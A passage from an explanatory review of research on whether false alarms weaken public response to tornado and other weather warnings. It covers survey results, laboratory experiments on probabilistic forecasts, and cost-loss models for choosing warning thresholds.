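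### Less sheltering where the recorded ratio was higher

Although people didn't seem to notice their county's FAR, Trainor and colleagues found that they were less likely to respond to warnings where it was higher. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the *odds* of an action, meaning the share of people who take it divided by the share who don't. The coefficient for taking any protective action was −0.020 for each percentage point of FAR. Ten more points therefore multiply the odds by:

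exp(−0.020 × 10) ≈ 0.82

A second regression divided the responses into sheltering, doing nothing, and a middle category of looking for information or protecting property.

| Response | Coefficient per point of FAR | Odds multiplied by, for ten more points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action, compared with none | −0.020 | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.94 |
| Seeking information or protecting property, compared with doing nothing | −0.027 | 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
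| Sheltering, compared with doing nothing | −0.049 | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.78 |

If half the people in one county take some action, about 45% would in a similar county with a FAR ten points higher. The drop in sheltering is larger. If half of those who either shelter or do nothing were to shelter in the first county, only 38% would in the second. That drop would be large enough to explain the lower of Simmons and Sutter's estimates of extra deaths.

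People without a family emergency plan had 0.46 times the odds of taking any action as people with one, about the same reduction as with 39 extra points of FAR. People with no children at home had 0.41 times the odds of people with children at home. These are also only associations, since a family that writes an emergency plan is probably cautious already.

Whether people thought false alarms were common or rare made no clear difference to what they did. This doesn't fit well with the cry-wolf claim that false alarms discourage people because people notice them. Trainor and colleagues suggest that false alarms may affect behaviour even if people misjudge how common they are. Someone who has gone to the basement several times for nothing may be slower to go again, without ever thinking about how often warnings are false. The question about frequency may also have been too crude to pick up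 what people had noticed. But something else about the counties could explain the differences in behaviour, and the design of the survey makes this hard to rule out.

### Seventeen counties and one recent storm

Everyone in a county has the same recorded FAR, so the survey contains at most 17 different FAR values and is closer to a comparison of 17 counties than of 804 people.

Fewer than half of the 804 seem to have entered the regressions, probably because the others had skipped at least one question. Trainor and colleagues report a measure of fit called Cox and Snell's R², which depends on the number of people, n, and on a test statistic, χ²:

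R² = 1 − exp(−χ² / n)

The regression on any action has an R² of 0.142 and a χ² of 56.156, which imply a sample of about 367 people. The same calculation gives about 319 people for the regression on sheltering.

An ordinary logistic regression treats these people as independent evidence about the FAR, but people in one county faced the same storm, heard the same sirens and watched the same television stations. Suppose these shared circumstances account for just 5% of the variation in how people responded. With about 22 people per county, the true standard error would be larger than the reported one by a factor of:

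√(1 + (22 − 1) × 0.05) ≈ 1.4

The estimate for taking any action would then be barely statistically significant. The estimate for sheltering would still be about three standard errors from zero, so it is harder to dismiss as chance.

Another worry, besides chance, is that the storm people were asked about affected their county's FAR. The researchers averaged the FAR over three years, including the year of the event. Suppose a county had four warnings in that period and the first three were false. Its FAR would be 75% if a tornado followed the fourth warning and 100% if none did. People also have more reason to shelter when there really is a tornado, since they may see it, hear it or watch it approach on television. A real tornado could therefore both lower a county's FAR and lead more of its residents to shelter, even if earlier false alarms had no effect on anyone.

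Of the 17 events, 14 included a confirmed tornado, two were false alarms and one had conflicting assessments. The tornadoes ranged from EF0 to EF4, and the regressions didn't adjust for their strength. Recalculating each county's FAR from the years before the event would be an easy check and would remove much of this problem.

Trainor and colleagues called their result the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the FAR and protective behaviour, but urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. That caution seems right, because the estimate for sheltering is large but much of it may reflect what happened on the day.

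### From mistakes to distrust

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, examined the steps between false alarms and behaviour. In a conference presentation with the same title, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) described a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, which they matched with the National Weather Service's warning records.

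They found a link at each step:

1. People's experience of warnings and tornadoes partly explained how accurate they thought the warning system was. Their knowledge and demographic characteristics mattered too.
2. People who thought the system was less accurate had less trust in the National Weather Service.
3. People with less trust were less likely to choose protective action when they read an imaginary warning.

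This is almost exactly the cry-wolf chain that its supporters describe. But an effect that passes through several steps can be real at every step and still be very small at the end. If a one-standard-deviation change in each step moved the next by 0.3 standard deviations, the combined effect across three links would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for an emergency manager to notice.

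The survey also can't establish whether perceiving more false alarms makes people less trusting or distrust makes them perceive more false alarms. People who distrust the government may remember false alarms better than correct warnings. Trainor and colleagues found that people with more trust in their local weather providers reported fewer false alarms, and acknowledged that each could influence the other. People with more trust were also somewhat more likely to act, although this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

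Ripberger and colleagues linked both false alarms and missed events to lower trust. If missed events damage trust too, forecasters can't protect their credibility just by warning less. After 2011, forecasters cut false alarms but missed more tornadoes, so some residents may have gained trust while others lost it. The net effect depends on how much each kind of mistake lowers trust and how many people notice it. Most people forget a false alarm within an hour, but a missed tornado that wrecks a school is likely to be on the news for days.

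### No effect in the Southeast

The southeastern survey is the best evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Its researchers calculated each county's FAR from five years of warnings and asked people whether they had taken physical action after an alert about a past tornado. They adjusted for age, gender, race, income, housing, children and state. People in counties with a higher recorded FAR or more warnings were no less likely to have acted.

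The researchers ran the regression separately on two halves of the sample. A ten-point increase in FAR multiplied the odds of taking action by 1.06 in one half (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.15) and by 1.03 in the other (0.94 to 1.13). Both intervals exclude 0.82, the figure Trainor and colleagues found for any action.

However, about 30% of the southeastern respondents lived in counties where *every* tornado warning in those five years had been false, and only about 1% lived in counties with no false alarms. The survey can compare counties where three-quarters of warnings were false with counties where all of them were, but it provides very little evidence about counties where most warnings came true. If people lose most of their trust as the FAR rises from 20% to 60%, these respondents would already have lost it, and the survey would find no effect.

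Its measure of action was also loose. Both going to a safe place and collecting supplies counted, and the alert could have been a watch instead of a warning. If false alarms had led some people to collect supplies but not take shelter, those people would still have answered yes. In the telephone survey, the link with the FAR was strongest for sheltering, which the southeastern survey did not measure separately.

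They also asked people who hadn't acted why not, and allowed more than one reason. About 1,340 had thought the storm was no threat, and 870 said past experience had shown they weren't in danger. Only about 460 had doubted that the alert was accurate. The 870 may include people who had learned from false alarms, but may equally include people who felt safe because they had come through real storms unharmed, as in the near-miss experiments.

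Most people (58%) said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said it would make them more likely to second-guess those warnings. A majority (55%) also said they would be more likely to look for more information before deciding whether to act. Some people must have given both the first and last answers, since the two percentages add up to more than 100. These answers are compatible, because a person can listen carefully to a warning and then go to the window to check it.

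These answers, like stated plans to evacuate, are weak evidence of what people would do. Also, about 31% of respondents chose the neutral answer to every statement.

The answers about feelings are more informative. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Embarrassment rose by only 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and shame by 0.09. At least for tornadoes, few people seem to feel foolish after responding to a false alarm, contrary to Mackie's suggestion. Sheltering at home is private and brief, so it gives people less to be embarrassed about than evacuating for a hurricane.

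### Do attentive people notice more false alarms?

Surprisingly, people in the southeastern survey who said that false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have taken action. Each additional ten points on the frequency scale multiplied the odds of taking action by about 1.08, compared with about 1.17 to 1.19 for the accuracy scale.

People who believe that warnings were false probably shelter more because they pay more attention to the weather, not because the belief itself makes them obey. They know when a warning has ended without a tornado, and they also take shelter when told to, while someone who sleeps through a warning doesn't learn how it ended or take shelter.

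In the invented example below, 100 people are attentive and 100 are not. In both groups, people who perceive many false alarms are 10 percentage points *less* likely to shelter than people who perceive few.

| | Perceive many false alarms | Perceive few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive people | 48 of 80 shelter (60%) | 14 of 20 shelter (70%) |
| Inattentive people | 4 of 20 shelter (20%) | 24 of 80 shelter (30%) |
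| Everyone | 52 of 100 shelter (52%) | 38 of 100 shelter (38%) |

In the table, perceiving false alarms makes people less likely to shelter. A researcher who had only the bottom row would conclude the opposite, because attentive people are much more likely both to perceive false alarms and to shelter. The southeastern researchers adjusted for several characteristics, but not for how closely people followed the weather, so their result could hide a similar cry-wolf effect.

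Sheltering can also make false alarms more memorable. A family that spent half an hour in a cupboard under the stairs is more likely to remember that no tornado came than a family that ignored the warning. Alternatively, some people may choose high numbers on any scale, which would also explain why the ratings for false alarms and for accuracy went up together.

Experts have begun to repeat this result to the public. In NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather communication at the University of Illinois, says that people who perceive more false alarms are more likely to shelter. He argues that people will accept many alerts if those alerts tell them what to do, and that repetitive or ineffective messages cause more fatigue than frequent ones. He may be right about the messages, but the link between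 perceived false alarms and sheltering is weak evidence for his view. The same link would also appear if attentive people noticed more false alarms and sheltered anyway, while false alarms led everyone else to stop heeding warnings.

### Students in Nebraska and survivors in Georgia

According to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found that Nebraska students who thought more warnings were false were less likely to seek shelter. Many students preferred to confirm the danger before sheltering, and some never sheltered during a warning.

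Either distrust caused by false alarms or a local myth would explain this result. Students believed the city was at less risk from tornadoes than the surrounding countryside, much as some Joplin residents believed in a protective bubble. A student who thinks tornadoes avoid the city will regard most warnings there as false and see little point in going to the basement. The myth could therefore produce the link even if students had learned nothing from past warnings.

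International students were more likely than others to seek shelter at first, but worse at choosing the safest action. Most had probably experienced fewer false alarms in Nebraska, so their greater tendency to seek shelter fits the cry-wolf claim. But they were also less familiar with tornadoes, and may have sought shelter because unfamiliar dangers can be more frightening.

Researchers using surveys can easily misinterpret the behaviour of people who want to shelter but can't. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia within 12 hours of each other in January 2017. The tornadoes killed 11 people in and around Adel and five in Albany. Most of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter.

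The interviewers found little complacency, which they defined as deliberately ignoring a threat and being unwilling to prepare for it, even though the local forecast office had issued more than 25 tornado warnings for southern Georgia that day. People followed the storms, judged their own danger and changed their plans as the storms developed, but many then found that they had nowhere safe to go. Someone in that position might say in a telephone survey that they had done nothing, and a researcher could count the answer as evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

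This could also affect the comparison of counties. If counties with more false alarms also have more homes without a safe room or basement, people there will shelter less often no matter how much they trust the forecast. Trainor's regressions adjusted for family plans and children but not for the type of home.

The interviews are poor evidence against a *mild* cry-wolf effect. Forecasters had been predicting severe weather for three days, so people were unusually alert, and the interviewers spoke only to survivors. The definition of complacency was also too strict to include someone who waited five extra minutes because the last three warnings had been false. Five minutes can matter a great deal when the average warning gives 13 minutes' notice.

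### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys measured different things under similar names.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | County record over three years | Action in a storm within the past month | Less action where the recorded FAR was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy, compared with warning records | Choice in an imaginary warning | Weaker response through lower trust |
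| *Cry Wolf Effect?* | County record over five years, and perceived frequency | Remembered action after a past alert | No effect of the record, slightly more action with higher perceived frequency |
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | Perceived share of false warnings | Likelihood of seeking shelter | Less sheltering with a higher perceived FAR |

The conflicting results on *perceived* false alarms are easier to explain. Paying attention to the weather makes people report more false alarms and shelter more. Distrust and local myths also make people report more false alarms, but shelter less. A survey's result depends on which of these influences is stronger among its respondents and on how it words the question. The results could therefore conflict whether a cry-wolf effect existed in all of the samples or in none of them.

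The conflict over recorded false alarms is more serious, because people's attention can't change how many tornadoes a county has. If the telephone survey and the southeastern survey measured the same effect on taking any action, that effect would have to be tiny. Even with Trainor's interval widened to allow for similarities among people in the same county, the two surveys agree only if a ten-point increase in FAR lowers the share of people acting from 50% to between 49% and 50%.

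The two surveys probably didn't measure quite the same thing. The southeastern survey couldn't detect a fall in sheltering if people did something less useful instead. Both surveys also used the false-alarm record for a whole county, although forecasters had been drawing warnings around individual storms since 2007. A family at the northern end of a county may never have received the false alarms issued for the southern end. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller than it is.

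On balance, the surveys suggest that false alarms are unlikely to have a large effect on whether people respond to warnings *at all*. They could still have a moderate effect on whether people go straight to shelter, and the main evidence for this is Trainor's data from 17 counties. People also don't seem to keep even a roughly accurate count of false alarms, so the public probably wouldn't notice if forecasters lowered the FAR by a few points.

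A survey that followed the same people over time would be much more convincing, because their earlier answers would show how attentive and trusting they were to begin with. Researchers could ask people what they did during one warning, record whether it was a false alarm, and ask again after the next warning. Illinois would have been a good place to try this in 2026. NPR Illinois reported that the state had 210 tornadoes by September, when the previous record for a whole year was 142, so many residents must have received several warnings within a few months.

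Existing projects are too small to show whether people notice false alarms and stop sheltering. *Tornado Tales* (Maciag, 2025) presents an online survey that anyone can complete after a tornado or a storm capable of producing one. Its questions include when people became concerned and what they did, so it could record how they respond to false alarms while their memories are fresh. But it received only 234 responses in its first 15 months, and people who volunteer to write about a storm are probably more interested in the weather than their neighbours are.

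## Laboratory tests of false alarms and of warnings with probabilities

Survey researchers struggle to separate the effect of false alarms from those of attention, local myths or poor housing because they can't control how many false alarms people receive. Experimenters can assign false alarms at random, so the groups are otherwise similar and any difference in how they respond comes from the warnings or from chance. The drawback is that participants are playing a game, usually for a few dollars.

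### Salting roads against ice

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to run a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the fullest account.

On each of 60 simulated nights, participants saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in virtual money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting therefore saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above 20% (1,000 / 5,000).

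LeClerc recruited 388 psychology students at the University of Washington. He dropped 34 who gave outlying temperature estimates or salted every night, which left 354. Besides course credit, students earned $3 if they finished with at least as much virtual money as they would have had by following the advice, plus $1 for each additional $5,000 of virtual money.

Each night, a computer program advised eight of the nine groups on whether to salt. LeClerc varied the program's warning threshold between groups. The last three columns below are calculated from his counts.

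| Program advised salting at a freezing chance of | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Missed freezes | FAR | POD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | 100% |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | 89% |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 67% |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | 39% |

For each threshold, one group saw only the temperature forecast and the advice, and another also saw the probability of freezing. The ninth group saw the forecast and got no advice.

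### Nine more false alarms

LeClerc measured trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely). His compliance score is the number of nights on which people's decisions matched the advice, divided by the number on which the no-advice group's decisions would have matched it. A score of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference. If the no-advice group would have matched the advice on 40 nights, a score of 1.10 means that the people who received it matched it on 44.

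| Threshold | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 1.10 | 1.23 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The main comparison is between the 20% threshold, which was best for participants' earnings, and the 10% threshold, which added nine false alarms. Average compliance across both kinds of group was 1.16 at the 20% threshold and 1.05 at 10%, a difference of about half a standard deviation. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

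Most of that difference came from people who could see the probabilities. Their compliance was 0.14 lower at the 10% threshold, compared with 0.06 lower for people who had only the advice. With about 40 people in each group, a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The extra advice to salt came on nights when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 20%, when salting costs more than it saves. Someone who saw "15%" and didn't salt was making a good decision, which is different from losing trust in the program.

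Good judgement probably isn't the whole explanation, because these people also trusted the forecasts less (2.38 against 2.83), even though both groups saw the same ones. Still, the experiment provides stronger evidence that extra false alarms lower trust than that they make people ignore warnings they should act on.

### Warning less didn't raise compliance

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms. Among people who had only the advice, compliance barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10. LeClerc's figures make a true gain in compliance of more than about 0.07 unlikely. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.69, but this could be due to chance.

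At the 40% threshold, the advice had no influence. The program advised against salting on 45 nights, and it froze on 11 of them, when not salting cost $5,000 a night. The compliance score also counts nights when the program advised against salting, so it could have fallen because people sensibly salted anyway.

If more false alarms lower compliance but fewer don't raise it, a service that already uses a sensible threshold won't get more people to comply by warning less often. In the experiment, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% lowered the FAR by only 4 points and the POD by 22. The National Weather Service similarly accepted more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms after 2011, and these results suggest that it shouldn't count on a better response to the remaining warnings to make up for the additional misses.

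But the asymmetry is uncertain. In the advice-only groups, whose warnings were most like an ordinary tornado warning, neither adding nor removing false alarms clearly changed compliance. The four thresholds also produced only FARs between 53% and 68%. That is close to the range for American tornado forecasters, but the experiment didn't test how people would treat a service that was usually right.

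### Adding the chance of freezing

Showing people the probability made more difference than changing the number of false alarms. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. It also lowered the expected cost of people's decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night, saving roughly $3,500 over the 60 nights. Always following the advice would have lowered the cost to $920 a night, so showing the probability achieved nearly half of that saving. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

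One explanation is that a mild night doesn't refute a stated 30% chance of freezing. Suppose a newcomer thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled or useless. The newcomer takes a plain warning almost as a promise, expecting a skilled forecaster's warnings to come true 90% of the time and a useless one's 20% of the time. After one false alarm, the probability that the forecaster is skilled falls from 50% to 11%:

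0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If the forecaster instead says there is a 30% chance, a skilled forecaster will see no freeze 70% of the time and a useless one 80% of the time. After one mild night, the probability of skill is still 47%:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.47

Bringing it down to 21% takes about ten mild nights in a row, each with a stated chance of 30%. When a forecaster states the probability, a few false alarms therefore do little to discredit the forecast, though a long run of them still can.

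The probability may also help by letting people tell a weak warning from a strong one. The program gave the same advice at 21% as at 50%, although salting was barely worthwhile at 21%. Being able to tell such warnings apart probably accounts for much of the benefit, since decisions improved much more clearly than trust did.

Stating a probability can also discourage people from acting when they should. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, where salting was worth the cost if the chance of freezing was above 17%, people who saw probabilities between about 17% and 23% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature. A 20% chance sounds like something that won't happen. This is a serious problem for rare disasters, because the stated chance will usually be low even when it is high enough to justify precautions.

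Explaining the advice without giving a number did not help. In the same earlier experiments, LeClerc told some participants how the program worked and that following it would benefit them in the long run, but they still ignored it. On average, participants followed the program for three nights before giving up.

### Forecasts that exaggerate

The probabilities in the salting game were accurate. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) examines what happens when the stated probabilities are misleading. The participants were 2,000 UK residents recruited online in July 2020.

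Participants went through ten imaginary seasons. In each, they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme and they had no protection. They saw a forecast probability, which came with a warning if it was 60% or more, then stated the most they would pay for protection. At the end, a computer picked one season to count and drew a random price between 0 and 500. Anyone who had offered at least that price bought protection and paid the price drawn, so nobody could gain by offering more or less than protection was worth to them.

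In the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, a second got forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, and a third got forecasts that often understated it. About half the seasons were extreme in every group. In the tenth season, every group got accurate forecasts, so any difference between groups in what people paid reflected their earlier experience. The first two columns of results below are derived from the percentages that Hembach-Stunden and colleagues report.

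| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | FAR | Average number of false alarms | Payment after a warning (points) | Payment after no warning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 25% | 1.2 | 330 | 170 |
| Exaggerated risk | 58% | 4.3 | 305 | 170 |
| Understated risk | about 80% | 1.2 | 349 | 202 |

People who had received many false alarms offered 25 points (about 8%) less after a warning. This cry-wolf effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations, but it lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final payment about as much as those in the last three.

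The response was much weaker than the evidence justified. In the exaggerating system, only about 43% of seasons with a warning were extreme, although the forecasts gave an average chance of about 70%. Someone who had fully learned this and wanted only the highest expected payout would have offered about 145 points less than someone with accurate forecasts. Nine seasons are too few to learn this fully, but people seem to have kept believing the warnings despite considerable reason to distrust them.

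In the third group, warnings were rare and about four in five were false, yet people offered more after a warning than people in either of the other groups did. They had been through many extreme seasons without a warning and may have concluded that the forecasts always understated the risk. They had also had no more false alarms than the accurate group. People may respond more to the number of false alarms they remember, or to how dangerous the world has seemed, than to the FAR.

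This also differs from the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, which linked missed events to lower trust and a weaker response. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found lower trust in both groups with inaccurate forecasts. But a missed event also shows people that the danger is real, and that seems to have mattered more than the lower trust in this game.

The stated probability generally affected payments more than past false alarms did. After many false alarms, people still raised their offers with the forecast probability about as steeply as everyone else. People who had experienced many missed events responded less to the probability once they had a warning, so they were more likely to overspend on low-probability warnings.

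### Tornado warnings with numbers

A standard tornado warning is a polygon on a map, and everyone inside it gets the same message even though the risk varies from place to place. Researchers have tested polygons that show the chance of a tornado at each point.

*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared five such formats with the plain polygon in two experiments. People who saw probabilities understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warning more. They also made better decisions overall when the polygon's edge marked about a 30% chance of a tornado, but not when it marked a 10% chance. At 10%, they made more correct decisions where the risk was high but fewer where it was low.

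Two other studies suggest that probabilities make people in the most danger more likely to act and others less likely. In *Effect of Providing the Uncertainty Information about a Tornado Occurrence*, Miran, Ling and colleagues found that when the chance of being affected was above 60%, people reported more fear and more protective action with probabilities than with a plain polygon. Fields (2025), in the master's thesis *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, showed 347 people three simulated warnings each. On average, those who saw plain polygons thought a tornado more likely and more severe, and were more inclined to take protective action, than those who saw probabilities. Fields interprets this as probabilities lowering perceived threat far from the tornado's expected path and raising it close to the path.

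That pattern could weaken the cry-wolf effect. A family at the edge of a warning polygon that stays upstairs and watches the radar at a 10% chance won't remember the warning as a wasted half hour in the basement. Similarly, in interviews with Qin and colleagues, people who had experienced tornadoes said they wouldn't shelter at 10% but would look for more information and pass it on. If the number is right, though, a tornado will hit one in ten of the places given a 10% chance.

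Fields also found little message fatigue, and people who reported more fatigue trusted forecasters more. But three simulated warnings in one study can't tire people the way years of real ones might.

### What people read into colours

Weather maps often show risk in colours, and people easily misread them. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues had 489 students respond to 40 simulated storms. Each storm moved towards the student's imaginary home, with seven updates on the chance of a tornado hitting the home. Students lost 303 points if they went to a shelter at the first update, more if they went later, and 1,500 if they were hit without shelter.

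After each update, students rated the likelihood of a hit by marking a line that ran from "impossible" to "certain", and rated its severity on a similar line. The table shows how far they overestimated the likelihood when the true chance was between 25% and 40%. The last column shows how much each student's severity ratings varied. It should be zero, because students were told in the instructions that every storm would have the same wind speeds.

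| Format | Overestimate of likelihood (percentage points) | Variation in severity ratings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch or warning | 34 | 15.4 |
| Colour | 42 | 18.5 |
| Colour and a percentage range | 34 | 16.0 |
| Percentage range | 25 | 13.5 |
| Exact percentage | 18 | 13.5 |

Students who saw only a colour made the largest errors on both measures. They took orange to mean a stronger tornado as well as a more likely one, and they trusted their forecasts least. Adding a percentage range to the colour helped, but the range alone worked better. *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues, 2020) found the same two mistakes among paid online workers.

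A person who reads a 30% chance as 72% expects 28 false alarms in every 100 such warnings but gets 70. Colours could therefore cause the disappointment that a stated probability is supposed to prevent, even if overestimating the danger sends people to the basement.

*The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making* (2019), a master's thesis on a similar task, also found that numerical probabilities didn't make students more cautious. Ordinary watches and warnings led to cautious decisions most often, while numerical probabilities led to the best decisions, understanding and trust. An emergency manager who only wants as many people as possible to shelter from the next storm might reasonably prefer the ordinary warning.

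### Games and real storms

A student in the salting game got up to 56 recommendations to salt in one session and learned whether each one was right. The average respondent's county in *Cry Wolf Effect?* would take about 18 years to get 45 tornado warnings, the number of recommendations given at the 20% threshold, and a resident might never learn the outcome of many of them. Rapid repetition probably makes people much better at noticing false alarms than they are in real life, so the games may overstate how much a difference of a few percentage points in FAR matters.

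The dangers in these games also occur far more often than real disasters do. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights, so students who stopped salting soon suffered the consequences. A family that ignores tornado warnings will probably go decades without being harmed. LeClerc notes that people tend to judge a risk as less likely when they learn about it from experience than from a description. False alarms about rare disasters could therefore do more damage than they did in the games.

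Laboratory experiments also leave out fear. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment during threatening weather, in which people changed their behaviour more when the warning came closer to the event. The researchers inferred that fear of an imminent threat drives the response. If so, people who hear a siren and see a black sky could still go to the basement after several false alarms, whereas a student in a laboratory with a few dollars at stake has only the forecast and the memory of past mistakes to go on.

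The costs in these games are another problem, especially when applying the results to tornadoes. In both the salting game and Gulacsik's tornado game, protection cost about a fifth of the penalty, so ignoring a 10% chance was correct. Sheltering from a real tornado is so little trouble compared with the possible harm that ignoring a 10% chance would be a serious mistake. The games are closer to hurricane evacuations, where leaving is expensive. Researchers would learn little from a game with realistic stakes for a tornado, because sensible players would shelter every time. LeClerc had to drop the students who chose protection every time.

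## Models that set the warning threshold when trust can be lost

In the salting game, students did best by salting whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, because salting cost a fifth of the penalty for ice. Forecasters can set a warning threshold the same way if they know what protection costs, what it prevents and how many people will comply. Compliance is difficult to estimate because it may depend on the threshold itself. Researchers have built several models of this problem, but they had to guess how strong the cry-wolf effect is.

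### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. If the chance of the event is p, people who don't protect themselves lose pL on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

p > C / L

*Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) traces this rule to a 1952 paper on weather forecasts. The person in the earlier example, who evacuates when the chance of harm exceeds 5%, is applying this rule.

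With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is also 5%. If a forecaster issues warnings at exactly that probability, and it is accurate, 19 in 20 warnings will be false. Responding to all 20 costs 20, and ignoring them leads to one loss of 20, so people break even. At a probability of 10%, 18 of 20 warnings are false, but responding to all of them still costs 20, which is half the 40 people would lose by ignoring them.

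A high FAR can therefore result from cheap protection rather than bad forecasting. Judging the forecasts requires checking whether events follow about 10% of the warnings issued when the forecast chance is 10%, 30% of those issued when it is 30%, and so on. In this example, the FAR for all warnings together will be lower than 95%, because the forecaster also warns when the chance is 30% or 80%.

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour when they run to help, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is then 60/600, or 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could be false. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms, which Roulston and Smith suggest was the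 villagers' mistake as much as the boy's.

### When compliance depends on the threshold

A forecaster who expects people to behave like the villagers may do better by warning less often. Roulston and Smith model this by letting a share q of people comply with each warning. Write c for C/L and t for the warning threshold. If the forecast probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the average loss, as a fraction of L, is

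J = 1/2 + qc(1 − t) − q(1 − t²)/2

The 1/2 is the loss without any warnings, since the event happens half the time. The next term adds the cost of protection, and the last subtracts the losses that protection prevents. If q doesn't depend on the threshold, J is lowest when t = c, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule.

Roulston and Smith then assume that q = t, so that 60% of people comply if forecasters warn only above 60%, and 10% comply if they warn above 10%. They chose this curve because it is simple, not because anyone had measured it. The best threshold becomes

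t* = 2c/3 + √(4c² − 6c + 3) / 3

For c = 0.05, this gives 0.033 + 0.549, or about 58%, instead of 5%. For L = 20, the table shows the average loss per occasion, which would be 10 without warnings.

| Threshold | FAR | Compliance (invented curve) | Average loss | Average loss if everyone complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | 5% | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 6.4 | 3.8 |
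| 90% | 5% | 90% | 8.4 | 8.2 |

Raising the threshold from 5% to 58% cuts the loss by a third on this compliance curve, but would nearly quadruple it if everyone always complied. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on the curve.

Roulston and Smith also tried a more flexible curve, q = t^λ, where λ is the strength of the cry-wolf effect. Everyone complies when λ is 0, and people tolerate fewer false alarms as λ rises. Raising the threshold helps most when the effect is moderate. With a C/L of 1%, a λ of about 0.2 and many high-probability forecasts, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts losses by more than half.

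Severe weather is different because forecasters are rarely confident that it is coming. At the time, the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather only when the chance was at least 60%. That seems far too high under the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it, but only if λ were above 1 and perhaps above 3. People that intolerant of false alarms respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come, so the choice of threshold makes little difference, and Roulston and Smith put the saving at less than 5%. The cry-wolf effect is therefore a rather weak defence of the 60% threshold.

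### Trust that changes from year to year

In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance depends only on the threshold, so a town that has just had five false alarms in a row responds like any other. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, instead simulated 1,000 years of river floods in a community that gains or loses trust after each warning. In their basic version, each year goes as follows:

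1. A computer program draws the year's highest river flow. There is a flood if the flow exceeds a fixed level, which represents the height of the levee.
2. An imperfect forecast gives the chance of a flood, and the forecaster warns if that chance reaches the threshold.
3. If there is a warning, people prepare. Their preparedness is the average of two scores, one for trust in warnings and one for memory of past floods.
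4. Trust rises by 0.1 after a hit and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed event. It doesn't change in a year with neither a warning nor a flood.
5. Memory rises after a damaging flood and otherwise fades by 2.8% a year.

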